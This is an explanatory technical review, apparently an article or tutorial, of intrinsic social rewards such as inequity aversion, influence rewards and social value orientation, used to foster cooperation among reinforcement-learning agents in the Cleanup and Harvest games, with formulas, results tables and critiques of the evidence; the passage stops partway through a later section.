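# Intrinsic social rewards for cooperation in the Cleanup and Harvest games

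## The two games and the idea of adding a social reward

Cleanup and Harvest are computer games in which several players move around a grid and collect apples. The players are usually learning agents, programs that begin by acting at random and adjust their behaviour based on the reward they receive. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with several such agents in one environment, use the games to study cooperation. In both games, agents that pursue only their own reward tend to ruin the apple supply they all depend on.

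Cleanup and Harvest are sequential social dilemmas, a class of games that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues defined in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. In the textbook example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player makes a single choice between cooperating and defecting. A sequential social dilemma instead runs over many steps, and each action is a small movement. "Cooperative" describes an agent's whole policy, the rule (here a neural network) that gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. An agent therefore has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

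Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators tried to get agents to cooperate in these games by adding a social term to their rewards. One method rewards an agent for influencing others, another for reaching a preferred split of reward between itself and others, and another for matching how others behave. All three came after inequity aversion, a method that was introduced with the present form of the games.

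### The rules of the two games

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the versions of the two games that the later work adopted. Five agents play an episode of 1,000 steps, and each sees only the 15 by 15 cells around itself. The map is 25 by 18 cells in Cleanup and 38 by 16 in Harvest, according to *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018). An agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple. Each agent has a fining beam, and an agent that uses it loses 1 point, while the agent it hits loses 50. These gains and losses make up the extrinsic reward, which is the reward that comes from the game itself.

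In Cleanup the apples grow in a field, and a river lies some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. Above a certain level none grow at all. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning pays nothing, and an agent has to leave the field to do it. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, write the chance per step that an apple regrows, in their version of the game, as

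0.03 × (0.32 − F) / 0.32

where F is the fraction of the river that waste covers. A clean river gives a chance of 3%, a river with 16% waste gives half of that, and from 32% upwards the chance is zero.

In Harvest, an apple's chance of regrowing depends on how many other apples remain within two cells of its spot. The supplement to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* gives the chance per step as 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. An empty spot therefore takes 20 steps on average to refill with three apples nearby, and 200 with one. A patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. The sustainable strategy is to pick from dense areas and leave the last few apples in each patch.

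Cleanup is therefore a public goods problem, where some agents have to give up some reward to provide what everyone uses, and Harvest is a commons problem, where everyone has to hold back from a shared stock. This difference matters for the methods because a reward that gets agents to do something useful may work poorly for getting them to hold back.

### How an agent learns, and why selfish agents fail

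Most of the agents in this line of work learn by an actor-critic method, which uses a network with two outputs. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" estimates the future reward from the current situation, giving less weight to later rewards. After a few steps, the algorithm adds the reward received to the critic's estimate for the new situation and compares the sum with the critic's earlier estimate. It makes the actions just taken more likely if the sum is higher and less likely if it is lower. Training repeats this over many millions of steps.

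The procedure takes no account of the other agents' welfare. Each agent has its own network and its own experience, and the others are a changing part of its environment. The procedure also gives little weight to distant consequences. With the usual discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 100 steps away is worth 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01.

A selfish agent, trained only on its own extrinsic reward, fails in Cleanup because cleaning the river earns it nothing directly, and the apples that grow go to whoever is standing in the field. Harvest has the opposite problem. As Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, the harvester keeps the whole benefit of an apple, but picking it slows regrowth for everyone. The larger the group, the smaller the harvester's own share of that loss. When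 they added players one at a time to a seven-player version of Harvest, groups of two to four sustained the apples in all five training runs, but performance collapsed with five or more.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) had already reported this in a forerunner of Harvest. At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. As the agents became better at finding apples, they began to strip the map, and after about 900 episodes of training the yield fell steeply. At the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. An agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably, so lack of skill does not explain the collapse. The groups later recovered by fighting, using a beam that removed its target from play for 25 steps and so left fewer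 agents harvesting at any one time. Harvest replaced this beam with the fine, which leaves its target in play.

More capable agents run into similar problems. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed teams of five language-model agents, using models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in extended versions of both games whose hidden rules the agents had to discover. Every team eventually exhausted the apples in the Harvest version, and in the Cleanup version the cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents. These agents reason from text and keep notes rather than learning from rewards over millions of steps, so their failures may have a different cause.

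### Schelling diagrams

Selfish learners might do badly in a game because the learning algorithm is weak, so their poor results don't prove that the game is a dilemma. The usual check is a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its two curves show what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the other players cooperate.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues count a game as a sequential social dilemma if its payoff curves meet three conditions. First, players earn more when all cooperate than when all defect. Second, they earn more when all cooperate than a lone cooperator earns among defectors. Third, players are tempted to defect by either "greed", where defectors earn more than cooperators when most others cooperate, or "fear", where defectors earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate.

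The researchers had to create cooperators and defectors artificially to draw the curves for a game this complex. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they took the cleaning beam away from some agents and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward. Both games met the conditions.

The easiest numbers to read come from people. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 participants play Cleanup in groups of five, with growth rates adjusted for human players, and classed each participant in each episode as a cooperator or a defector by the amount of cleaning done. The average number of apples per player was:

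| | Player cooperates | Player defects |
|---|---|---|
| All four others cooperate | 372 | 466 |
| All four others defect | 150 | 110 |

Everyone is far better off in a group of cleaners than in a group of free riders. But a player whose companions all clean can gain more than 90 extra apples by staying in the field. In the bottom row, where nobody else cleans, a player does better by cleaning, so fear of being exploited is no reason to defect. Cleanup is therefore a dilemma of greed, and the earlier diagram from trained agents had the same pattern. Harvest is harsher, because in the seven-player version that Willis and colleagues tested, a player did better by defecting no matter how many others cooperated.

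### Changing the reward

If the payoffs make selfishness the better policy, one remedy is to train the agents on different payoffs. The general form is

total reward = extrinsic reward + weight × intrinsic reward

The designer adds an intrinsic reward to the reward from the game, with a weight that sets how much it counts relative to apples and fines. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a weight on both the game reward and the intrinsic reward, but the idea is the same. The same learning algorithm now raises the total reward, so in effect the agents learn a different game on the same map, and the best policy in the original game may not be the best in the new one.

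An experiment by Willis and colleagues suggests roughly how large the change may have to be. They had each of seven agents keep a fixed share of its reward and divide the rest equally among the other six. These transfers are not intrinsic rewards, but they alter the training payoffs in a comparable way. In Harvest, the agents collected an average of 208 apples between them when each kept 46% of its reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. Cleanup needed slightly more sharing, with a threshold at about 25% kept. These thresholds are rough estimates because each setting had five training runs.

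Success, however, is still measured by extrinsic reward, because otherwise a designer could produce any score by making the intrinsic reward large enough. Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary process to choose the intrinsic reward and trained each policy on the sum of intrinsic and extrinsic reward, but they judged the outcome by apples collected minus fines.

### Collective return and equality

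Two measures do most of the scoring. An agent's return is its extrinsic reward added up over an episode, and the collective return is the sum of the returns of all agents in the group. (Perolat and colleagues, who introduced both measures for games of this kind, also divide by the number of steps, which changes only the scale.) Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

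equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the return of agent i, N is the number of agents, and the double sum runs over every ordered pair.

If five agents each have a return of 100, the collective return is 500, all the differences are zero, and equality is 1. If one agent instead earns 500 and the other four earn nothing, the collective return is still 500. The rich agent differs by 500 from each of the four others, and each pair counts twice, so the differences add up to 4,000. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 500 = 5,000 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.8 and an equality of 0.2, the lowest value five agents can reach as long as no return is negative. Heavy fines can push returns below zero, and equality is then no longer confined to its usual range.

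The second case has occurred in experiments. Jaques and colleagues tried the obvious social reward, in which each agent receives its own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. The collective return went up in both games, but equality was extremely low. In Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points in total left at least one agent with a return of zero or less. They also found that a Harvest group can score highly because one member never learns to pick apples, which leaves more for the rest. They excluded such runs from their main results.

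### Inequity aversion

The method that the later work set out to improve on builds a dislike of unequal outcomes into the reward itself. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues took it from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who used it to explain why people in laboratory games give up money to avoid unfair results. In Cleanup and Harvest, agent i learns from the reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

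where rᵢ is its extrinsic reward at that step and the sums run over the other agents. The quantity e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards that fades with time:

eⱼ(now) = γλ × eⱼ(one step ago) + rⱼ(now)

γ is the discount factor and λ a setting that controls how fast the total fades. Without this smoothing the comparison would be nearly meaningless, since two agents seldom eat at the same instant. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the researchers liken it to envy. The β term penalises it for having more, which they liken to guilt. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

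Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have zero. With those settings, guilt lowers the leader's reward by 0.05/4 × 40 = 0.5 points per step, and envy lowers each other agent's reward by 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points.

In Cleanup, guilt helped but envy did not. A guilty agent can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two learned to clean steadily, and the collective return rose well above that of selfish agents. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a good deal, even when only one agent in the group was envious. An agent that has fallen behind can narrow the gap by fining the leader, which punishes over-harvesting at about the moment it happens. Timing seems to explain much of the effect. When the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that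 the reward works by turning a distant loss into an immediate one.

Both successes had drawbacks. Envious agents saved the apples in Harvest but lost much of the group's reward to fines. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so cooperation lasts only if most of the group is guilty.

The formula also creates a practical difficulty, because each agent needs the running totals of all the others to compute its own reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues let every agent observe these totals at every step. Jaques and colleagues objected that methods that depend on seeing other agents' rewards, or on rewards hand-crafted for one environment, rule out training agents independently across many environments. They looked instead for a social reward that an agent could work out from the others' actions.

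## Rewarding agents for influencing others

Jaques and colleagues use influence as the intrinsic part of an agent's total reward. An agent earns this influence reward when its action changes what another agent is likely to do next. The reward depends on how other agents respond, but not on how many apples they collect. This removes the practical difficulty with inequity aversion, which needs everyone's rewards, but the influence reward also does not depend on whether the others end up better off.

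### Calculating influence

Suppose agent j sees agent k's action before choosing its own. Agent j's conditional policy, p(aⱼ | aₖ, s), gives the probability of each action j might take, given k's action aₖ and j's situation s, which includes j's memory of the episode so far.

The next step is to work out how j would have responded if k had acted differently. The algorithm replaces k's action with the alternatives, known as counterfactual actions, and keeps everything else the same. It then averages j's probabilities over k's possible actions, weighting each by how likely k was to take it. The result is j's marginal policy, which describes how j would act if it took no account of k:

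p(aⱼ | s) = Σ p(aⱼ | ãₖ, s) × p(ãₖ | s)

The sum runs over k's possible actions ãₖ. The influence reward is the gap between the conditional and the marginal policy. Jaques and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

influence of k on j = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) × ln [p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) / p(aⱼ | s)]

This sum runs over j's possible actions. If there are several other agents, k receives the total of its influence on each of them.

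For example, suppose k either moves or stays, with probability 0.5 each. Agent j goes up with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays, and otherwise goes down. The marginal probability that j goes up is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If k moves, its influence reward is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37

By symmetry, k also earns 0.37 for staying.

If k always moves, the reward is zero because j's marginal policy equals its conditional policy, even though j would still respond to a change in k's behaviour. If k moves nine times out of ten, moving earns only 0.025 and staying earns 1.24. The reward therefore favours agents whose behaviour varies in a way that others respond to.

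The formula does not depend on how going up affects j, so k receives a reward of 0.37 for moving whether going up leads j to an apple or into a fining beam.

The influence reward, averaged over k's actions, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example it is 0.37. The maximum would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69, if j's action always revealed what k had done. Jaques and colleagues reward each action for its own effect because an agent can then learn more easily which of its actions were influential. They add that whether training maximises mutual information depends on how the learning goes.

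They expected a reward for influence to help for two reasons. Agents whose actions carry information about each other should coordinate better. Linking the agents' actions should also reduce the noise in each agent's learning updates, which grows with group size. The idea has a precedent in empowerment, an intrinsic reward for single agents based on the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of its environment. Influence is a social version, in which an agent gains control over another agent's behaviour.

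### A test with a trapped agent

To check that the reward worked as intended, Jaques and colleagues built a small environment with one agent locked in a box and another free to eat apples that never ran out. The free agent could also open the box. After training, a selfish agent opened it in 0% of runs, and an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. The influence reward spiked when the box opened, because the trapped agent could then act in new ways.

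Both agents benefited, but the test was easy. Apples were unlimited, so the agent that opened the box gave up only a moment of eating time, whereas cooperating in Cleanup and Harvest requires a real sacrifice.

### Three versions in Cleanup and Harvest

The basic version calculates influence directly from the other agents' policy networks, so the agents cannot train independently. Influence also runs in only one direction. The influencers act first, and the other agents see those actions before choosing their own, even when the influencer is out of view. The best setting was one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

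Seeing other agents' actions might help by itself, so Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had this information but no influence reward. These agents did better than selfish ones, and agents with the influence reward eventually did better still in both games.

In one high-scoring Cleanup group, the single influencer learned to signal the presence of apples by moving only when it was going after one. The other agents wandered around while waiting for apples to grow. An agent too far away to see the apples could therefore tell from the influencer's movement whether there were any. In one episode, an agent that had been cleaning the river could tell that no apples had appeared yet because the influencer was standing still. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of honeybees, and they saw something similar in Harvest. The behaviour fits the influence reward well because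 the influencer's actions vary and the others have a reason to respond. But these examples were picked from successful groups, so they don't show how often such signals develop.

The second version gives the agents a message channel. At each step, every agent sends one symbol, which all the others receive at the next step. The symbols start with no meaning. A separate output of the network chooses them and learns from the influence reward, which now measures how much a symbol changes the listener's next action. The part of the network that moves the agent learns only from extrinsic reward. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message output on influence alone.

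Selfish agents usually fail to learn to use a communication channel like this. Agents with the influence reward used symbols more consistently than agents that had the channel but no such reward, and they collected more apples for most of training. Influence was rare, rising above its average in fewer than 10% of steps. In those steps, the symbol sent was clearly linked to what the listener did next.

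Agents that were more open to influence also tended to get more extrinsic reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and training runs, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits with the messages carrying useful information. It is weaker evidence that listening caused the higher reward, because an agent that had learned the game well might both get more reward and respond more to others.

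In the third version, agents don't need access to each other's networks. Each agent learns a model that predicts the others' next actions from their previous actions and what the agent can see. It then tries out counterfactual actions in this model to calculate its influence reward. Every agent can now influence every other, because the reward is based on the others' actions at the next step. An agent is rewarded only for influencing agents within its view, where its predictions are more accurate. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may encourage agents to stay close together.

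The final collective returns were:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat selfish agents in both games. Compared with inequity aversion, the basic influence and message versions do better in Harvest and worse in Cleanup, while the version that models other agents does better in Cleanup and worse in Harvest. The claim by Jaques and colleagues that influence agents surpassed the earlier results is true only if one picks a different version for each game.

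The version with a model of other agents matters most for the original aim of training agents independently, because it is the only version that allows this. It scores best in Cleanup, but in Harvest it scores only about 100 points more than selfish agents.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Jaques and colleagues used random search to choose the settings for each method, then reported results for the best settings, trained from five random starting points (seeds). Reporting only the best of many settings tends to overstate a method's performance, especially if the method has more settings to adjust, as the influence agents did. But the influence agents still led when the researchers averaged over the five best settings for each method. They also led when the researchers multiplied collective return by equality, so their gains did not come simply from a few agents taking everything.

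The settings also complicate the account of why the method works. For basic influence, the best setting in Cleanup used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure related to the KL divergence, and the best in Harvest used pointwise mutual information, which is computed only for the action the other agent took. Neither used the KL divergence itself. The best Cleanup setting also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced, so the score of 190 does not come from rewarding the influencer alone.

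The Harvest scores leave out the misleading runs in which at least one agent never learned to pick apples, so they describe only groups in which every agent learned to.

The comparison with inequity aversion is the least reliable part of the table. Jaques and colleagues took the scores of 275 and 750 from the earlier work and did not retrain those agents, so differences in tuning or training time may explain part of the gap. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), which introduced agents that learn to give each other rewards, roughly compares learning speed in Cleanup using the published curves. Inequity aversion reached about 250 points within 160 million steps, while basic influence reached about 200 after 300 million.

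Later tests by other researchers were less encouraging. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) tried to speed up learning in both games by combining empowerment with curiosity, a reward for exploring the unfamiliar. Heemskerk trained several types of agent with and without intrinsic rewards and found no conclusive evidence that these rewards changed the outcome. The agents learned with PPO, whereas Jaques and colleagues had used A3C, another actor-critic algorithm. PPO also failed altogether in Harvest. But Heemskerk did not tune the settings and limits both findings to untuned settings, so the thesis is weak evidence against the influence reward.

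Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques first developed the public code for the games, and Heemskerk later extended it. A copy published by timf34, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, gives results only for untuned PPO and notes that A3C "remains untested", so the code does not settle the matter.

In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) compared several methods using PPO and tuned the settings for each. In Cleanup, agents with the influence reward and a model of others did only marginally better than selfish agents and about as well as agents with plain curiosity. The benefit may therefore come from more varied behaviour rather than from anything social. In Harvest, most methods performed similarly.

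However, Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps. In their basic experiment, Jaques and colleagues took between 20 million and 350 million steps just to raise the influence reward to its full weight. Xiang and colleagues' test shows that influence does not produce quick gains, but it is weak evidence of what happens after long training.

### Influence can be harmful

The main objection to the method is that its formula rewards an agent for changing what others do, whether by showing them where the apples are or by blocking their path or driving them away with the fining beam. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be necessary for coordination, but that it may also be possible to influence another agent "in a non-cooperative way". Whether cooperation follows may depend on the environment and on the balance between influence and extrinsic reward.

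They argue that the message channel avoids this problem. Nothing forces a listener to act on a message, and the part of its network that chooses movements learns only from extrinsic reward. A listener should therefore learn to ignore messages that don't help it, and a sender can gain influence only by sending useful ones.

This argument is reasonable for messages but doesn't carry over to physical actions, because an agent cannot ignore another agent that stands in its way. The best scores in both games came from versions that reward influence through actions (392 in Cleanup, with a model of other agents, and 1,073 in Harvest, with basic influence), so the argument does not cover the method's strongest results.

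When agents meet repeatedly, a sender that misleads its listeners loses influence as they learn to disregard it, but Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold when agents meet only once. A message that helps its listener may also still hurt the group. In Harvest, for example, an agent directed to the last apples in a patch would earn a few points by collecting them, but the patch would not grow back.

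Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) make a related criticism in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. The KL divergence measures how much another agent's behaviour changes but not in what way, so an agent cannot use the reward to encourage helpful behaviour in particular. They conclude that the reward has limited use for promoting cooperation, and they instead measure influence on another agent's expected return.

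The criticism is correct about the formula. The influence reward does not favour cooperation, so any cooperation has to come from the game and the extrinsic reward. But the criticism doesn't explain away the higher scores, since the agents in Cleanup and Harvest learned from apples and fines as well as influence.

### Giving influence a direction

Several later methods add what the formula leaves out. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) defines a more general influence reward with three terms. The first is the original reward for changing another agent's behaviour. The second multiplies that influence by the influenced agent's reward, so it is larger when that agent is doing well. The third rewards influence on the other agent's expected future reward. When the terms were tested separately in Consume/Explore, a four-agent game, the second gave the highest return and the first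 led to the most exploration. This is a first indication that the direction of influence matters, but the test used only three seeds and a different game from Cleanup and Harvest. The second term also brings back the need to know other agents' rewards.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) return to empowerment in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They point out that the influence reward rewards an agent whether or not anyone benefits. In their method, an agent increases either its own control over its future ("egoistic") or another agent's control over its future ("altruistic"). They tried this on two pendulums joined by an elastic cord, with each agent turning its own pendulum. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung upright and held the other down. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright.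 When one agent was altruistic, the other could get upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

However, helping one agent can harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander in small grid worlds and trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant was able to do, the bystander had less empowerment than it did with an assistant that acted at random. In one case the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

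Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to increase the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. In 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. But the user earned significantly less reward. Using this kind of reward with a group of five agents in Cleanup or Harvest would also require deciding how much weight to give each agent.

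Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, return to the original aim of avoiding the use of other agents' rewards, but they do not reward influence. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies this model to what the others see and do. An agent that has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 point can credit another agent with a point for eating one. These estimates can replace the true rewards in methods such as inequity aversion.

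In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used the estimates and a forecast of how well each agent would soon do collected more than agents that saw the true rewards. The five agents using the estimates and forecast split both the cleaning and the apples about equally. The forecast helped because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor but will soon have apples to eat. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards still collected more.

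During training, the method requires each agent to have the others' observations as well as their actions, and the estimates match the true rewards only if all agents value the same things. In the main experiments, the agents also saw the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited them to the usual 15 by 15 window, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed because the forecasts became misleading. Agents that valued the others' gains, and used the estimates to adjust their learning updates instead of their rewards, continued to cooperate.

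## Giving agents different degrees of concern for others

The influence reward does not depend on whether other agents end up better off. A more direct approach is to set a target for how an agent's reward should compare with everyone else's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took such a target from social psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) expresses how a person prefers to split rewards with others as an angle. At 0° the person is selfish, at 45° they want equal shares, and at 90° they want others to have everything. Earlier work on sharing rewards had usually given every agent the same preferences, but McKee and colleagues also trained populations whose agents had different angles.

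### The given matrix and the effective matrix

The method draws on interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut presented in 1978 to explain why people often depart from game theory's predictions. The rules of a game fix the "given matrix", a table of what each player receives for each combination of choices. Players then revalue those outcomes according to their own preferences and act on the resulting "effective matrix".

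In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In this given matrix, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. An altruist who counts only the other player's payoff has a different effective matrix. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 to the altruist and defecting is worth 0. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is therefore better for the altruist in both cases, although the rules of the game are the same.

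An agent's extrinsic reward corresponds to the given matrix, and its total reward, including the intrinsic term, to the effective matrix.

### The reward angle

To compare the actual split of reward with the target, McKee and colleagues calculate a reward angle:

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward)

The agent then learns from

U = r − w × |target angle − θ|

where r is its extrinsic reward and w is a weight. As in inequity aversion, the angle uses running totals of recent rewards, so each agent needs to know what the others have earned.

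Suppose an agent's running total is 4 and the others average 1. The agent's reward angle is arctan(1/4), or about 14°, so if its target is 75°, the gap is 61°. Assuming the formula measures angles in radians, the gap is 1.06, and with w = 0.2 the penalty is about 0.21 points per step. In degrees, the penalty would be about 12 points, far more than the 1 point for an apple.

The angle depends only on the ratio between the rewards, so totals of 4 and 1 give the same penalty as totals of 400 and 100. An agent can therefore reduce its penalty by helping the others or by earning less itself. Only the extrinsic reward favours a larger harvest. The term "altruistic" describes only the target of an agent with a 90° target, because the agent still receives the full point for each apple it eats.

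### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in clearly separate patches. As in Harvest, apples do not grow back in a patch once agents have picked them all.

Each population had 30 agents, and five of them, chosen at random, played in each episode. For each game, the researchers trained 12 homogeneous populations, in which all agents had the same SVO. Four of these populations had an SVO of 0°, four had 45° and four had 90°. They also trained 80 heterogeneous populations, with SVOs drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° and a standard deviation from 5.6° to 11.3°. The weight w was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, the values that had worked best for populations of altruists.

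The main results were:

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

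The collective returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, because the typical individual returns in the same experiments are too low for five agents to reach those totals. If so, the best Cleanup result is equivalent to about 323 points for a group of five, and none of these figures can be compared directly with the returns of the influence agents.

Pure altruists collected the most reward in HarvestPatch, but in Cleanup the mixed 75° populations collected more than three times as much as the altruists. Rewards were also far more equal within the mixed populations in both games.

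A few agents with high returns can raise the collective return, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns, which are high only if at least half the population does well. In HarvestPatch, the median return averaged 27.8 across all mixed populations and 15.8 across all homogeneous ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

### Why altruists split into workers and earners

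The low equality among pure altruists follows from the formula. If five agents in Cleanup all have a 90° target and earn equal amounts, each has a reward angle of 45° and a penalty of about 0.08 points per step. If one agent eats all the apples and the other four earn nothing, those four have an angle of exactly 90° and no penalty, while the earner has a penalty of about 0.16 per step. This arrangement can last because the four workers have reached their target and the apples can make up for the earner's penalty.

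McKee and colleagues found this division in their altruistic populations, where most agents supported the group and drew their reward mainly from the intrinsic term, while a few specialised in eating. They count this as a failure to learn a general policy, since the workers do the same job whichever agents they meet. Kelley and Thibaut had noticed a similar problem in two-person games. When one player acts for the other's benefit, the other often does better by pursuing their own interests than by being equally selfless.

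The collective-reward test by Jaques and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and it also left some agents in Cleanup with nothing. The version that worked best in both games added 0.85 times the others' rewards to an agent's own. A cleaner then receives 0.85 points whenever another agent eats an apple, so it gains little by leaving the river to eat the apple itself.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Cleanup and gave each agent the pair's average reward. In all 10 runs, one agent cleaned and the other did not. Selfish pairs also split this way in all 10 runs, presumably because a lone cleaner with one companion can still eat some of the apples its cleaning produces. Sharing rewards is therefore not the only cause of specialisation, at least in very small groups.

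### What agents with a high SVO did

To see how SVO affected behaviour, McKee and colleagues picked one successful mixed population for each game, with a mean of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. Agents with higher targets tended to have higher reward angles, though they acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified.

In HarvestPatch, agents with a higher SVO were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and stayed further away from other agents. Distance helps because several agents in one patch can strip it quickly, whereas an agent on its own can wait for the apples to regrow.

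In Cleanup, agents with a higher SVO removed more waste and headed for the river earlier, while apples were still in view. Starting early helps because a group that cleans only once the field is empty has to wait for the next crop. The link between SVO and timing remained after the researchers accounted for how often each agent went to the river.

These patterns show that the targets produced recognisably cooperative behaviour. However, they come from only one population per game, and the researchers chose both populations from those that performed well.

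### Whether diversity is the cause

McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences let populations avoid the altruists' split. A simpler possibility, based on their published design, is that a target of about 75° works better than one of 90°, with or without diversity.

Their best mixed populations had both a spread of SVOs and a lower average than the pure altruists, and they trained no homogeneous population at 75° to separate the two effects. The lower average could matter by itself. An agent that earns nothing while others eat has a reward angle of 90°, which matches a 90° target but exceeds a 75° one. An agent with a 75° target therefore has a reason to eat some apples, even if all its companions have the same target.

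The only average that appears in both kinds of population is 45°, and diversity made little difference there. The mixed populations collected about 15% more in HarvestPatch, but their returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 236. In Cleanup, both kinds collected almost nothing.

The comparison of median returns has a related weakness, because a third of the homogeneous populations were entirely selfish, while every mixed population had an average SVO of at least 15°. The mixed group also included populations with averages of 60° and 75°, which collected nearly all of that group's apples in Cleanup.

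McKee and colleagues tested the effect of spread among the mixed populations. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a higher median return mainly when the average SVO was also high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). In Cleanup, where the mixed populations had their clearest advantage, the same interaction was not significant (p = 0.30). The test covered only a narrow range of spreads, so it could have missed a real effect.

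A follow-up, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), compared identical with diverse SVOs in HarvestPatch, using populations of four. Its score for how differently the agents acted was 0.30 with no SVOs, 0.30 with identical SVOs and 0.37 with diverse ones. Diverse SVOs thus led to more varied behaviour, but this comparison does not measure whether the agents earned more. Training homogeneous populations at 60° and 75° would be a more direct test.

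### Meeting unfamiliar partners

If diversity produces more general policies, agents that train in diverse company should cope better with strangers. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested this, but with a different formula:

effective reward = r × cos θ + r̄ × sin θ

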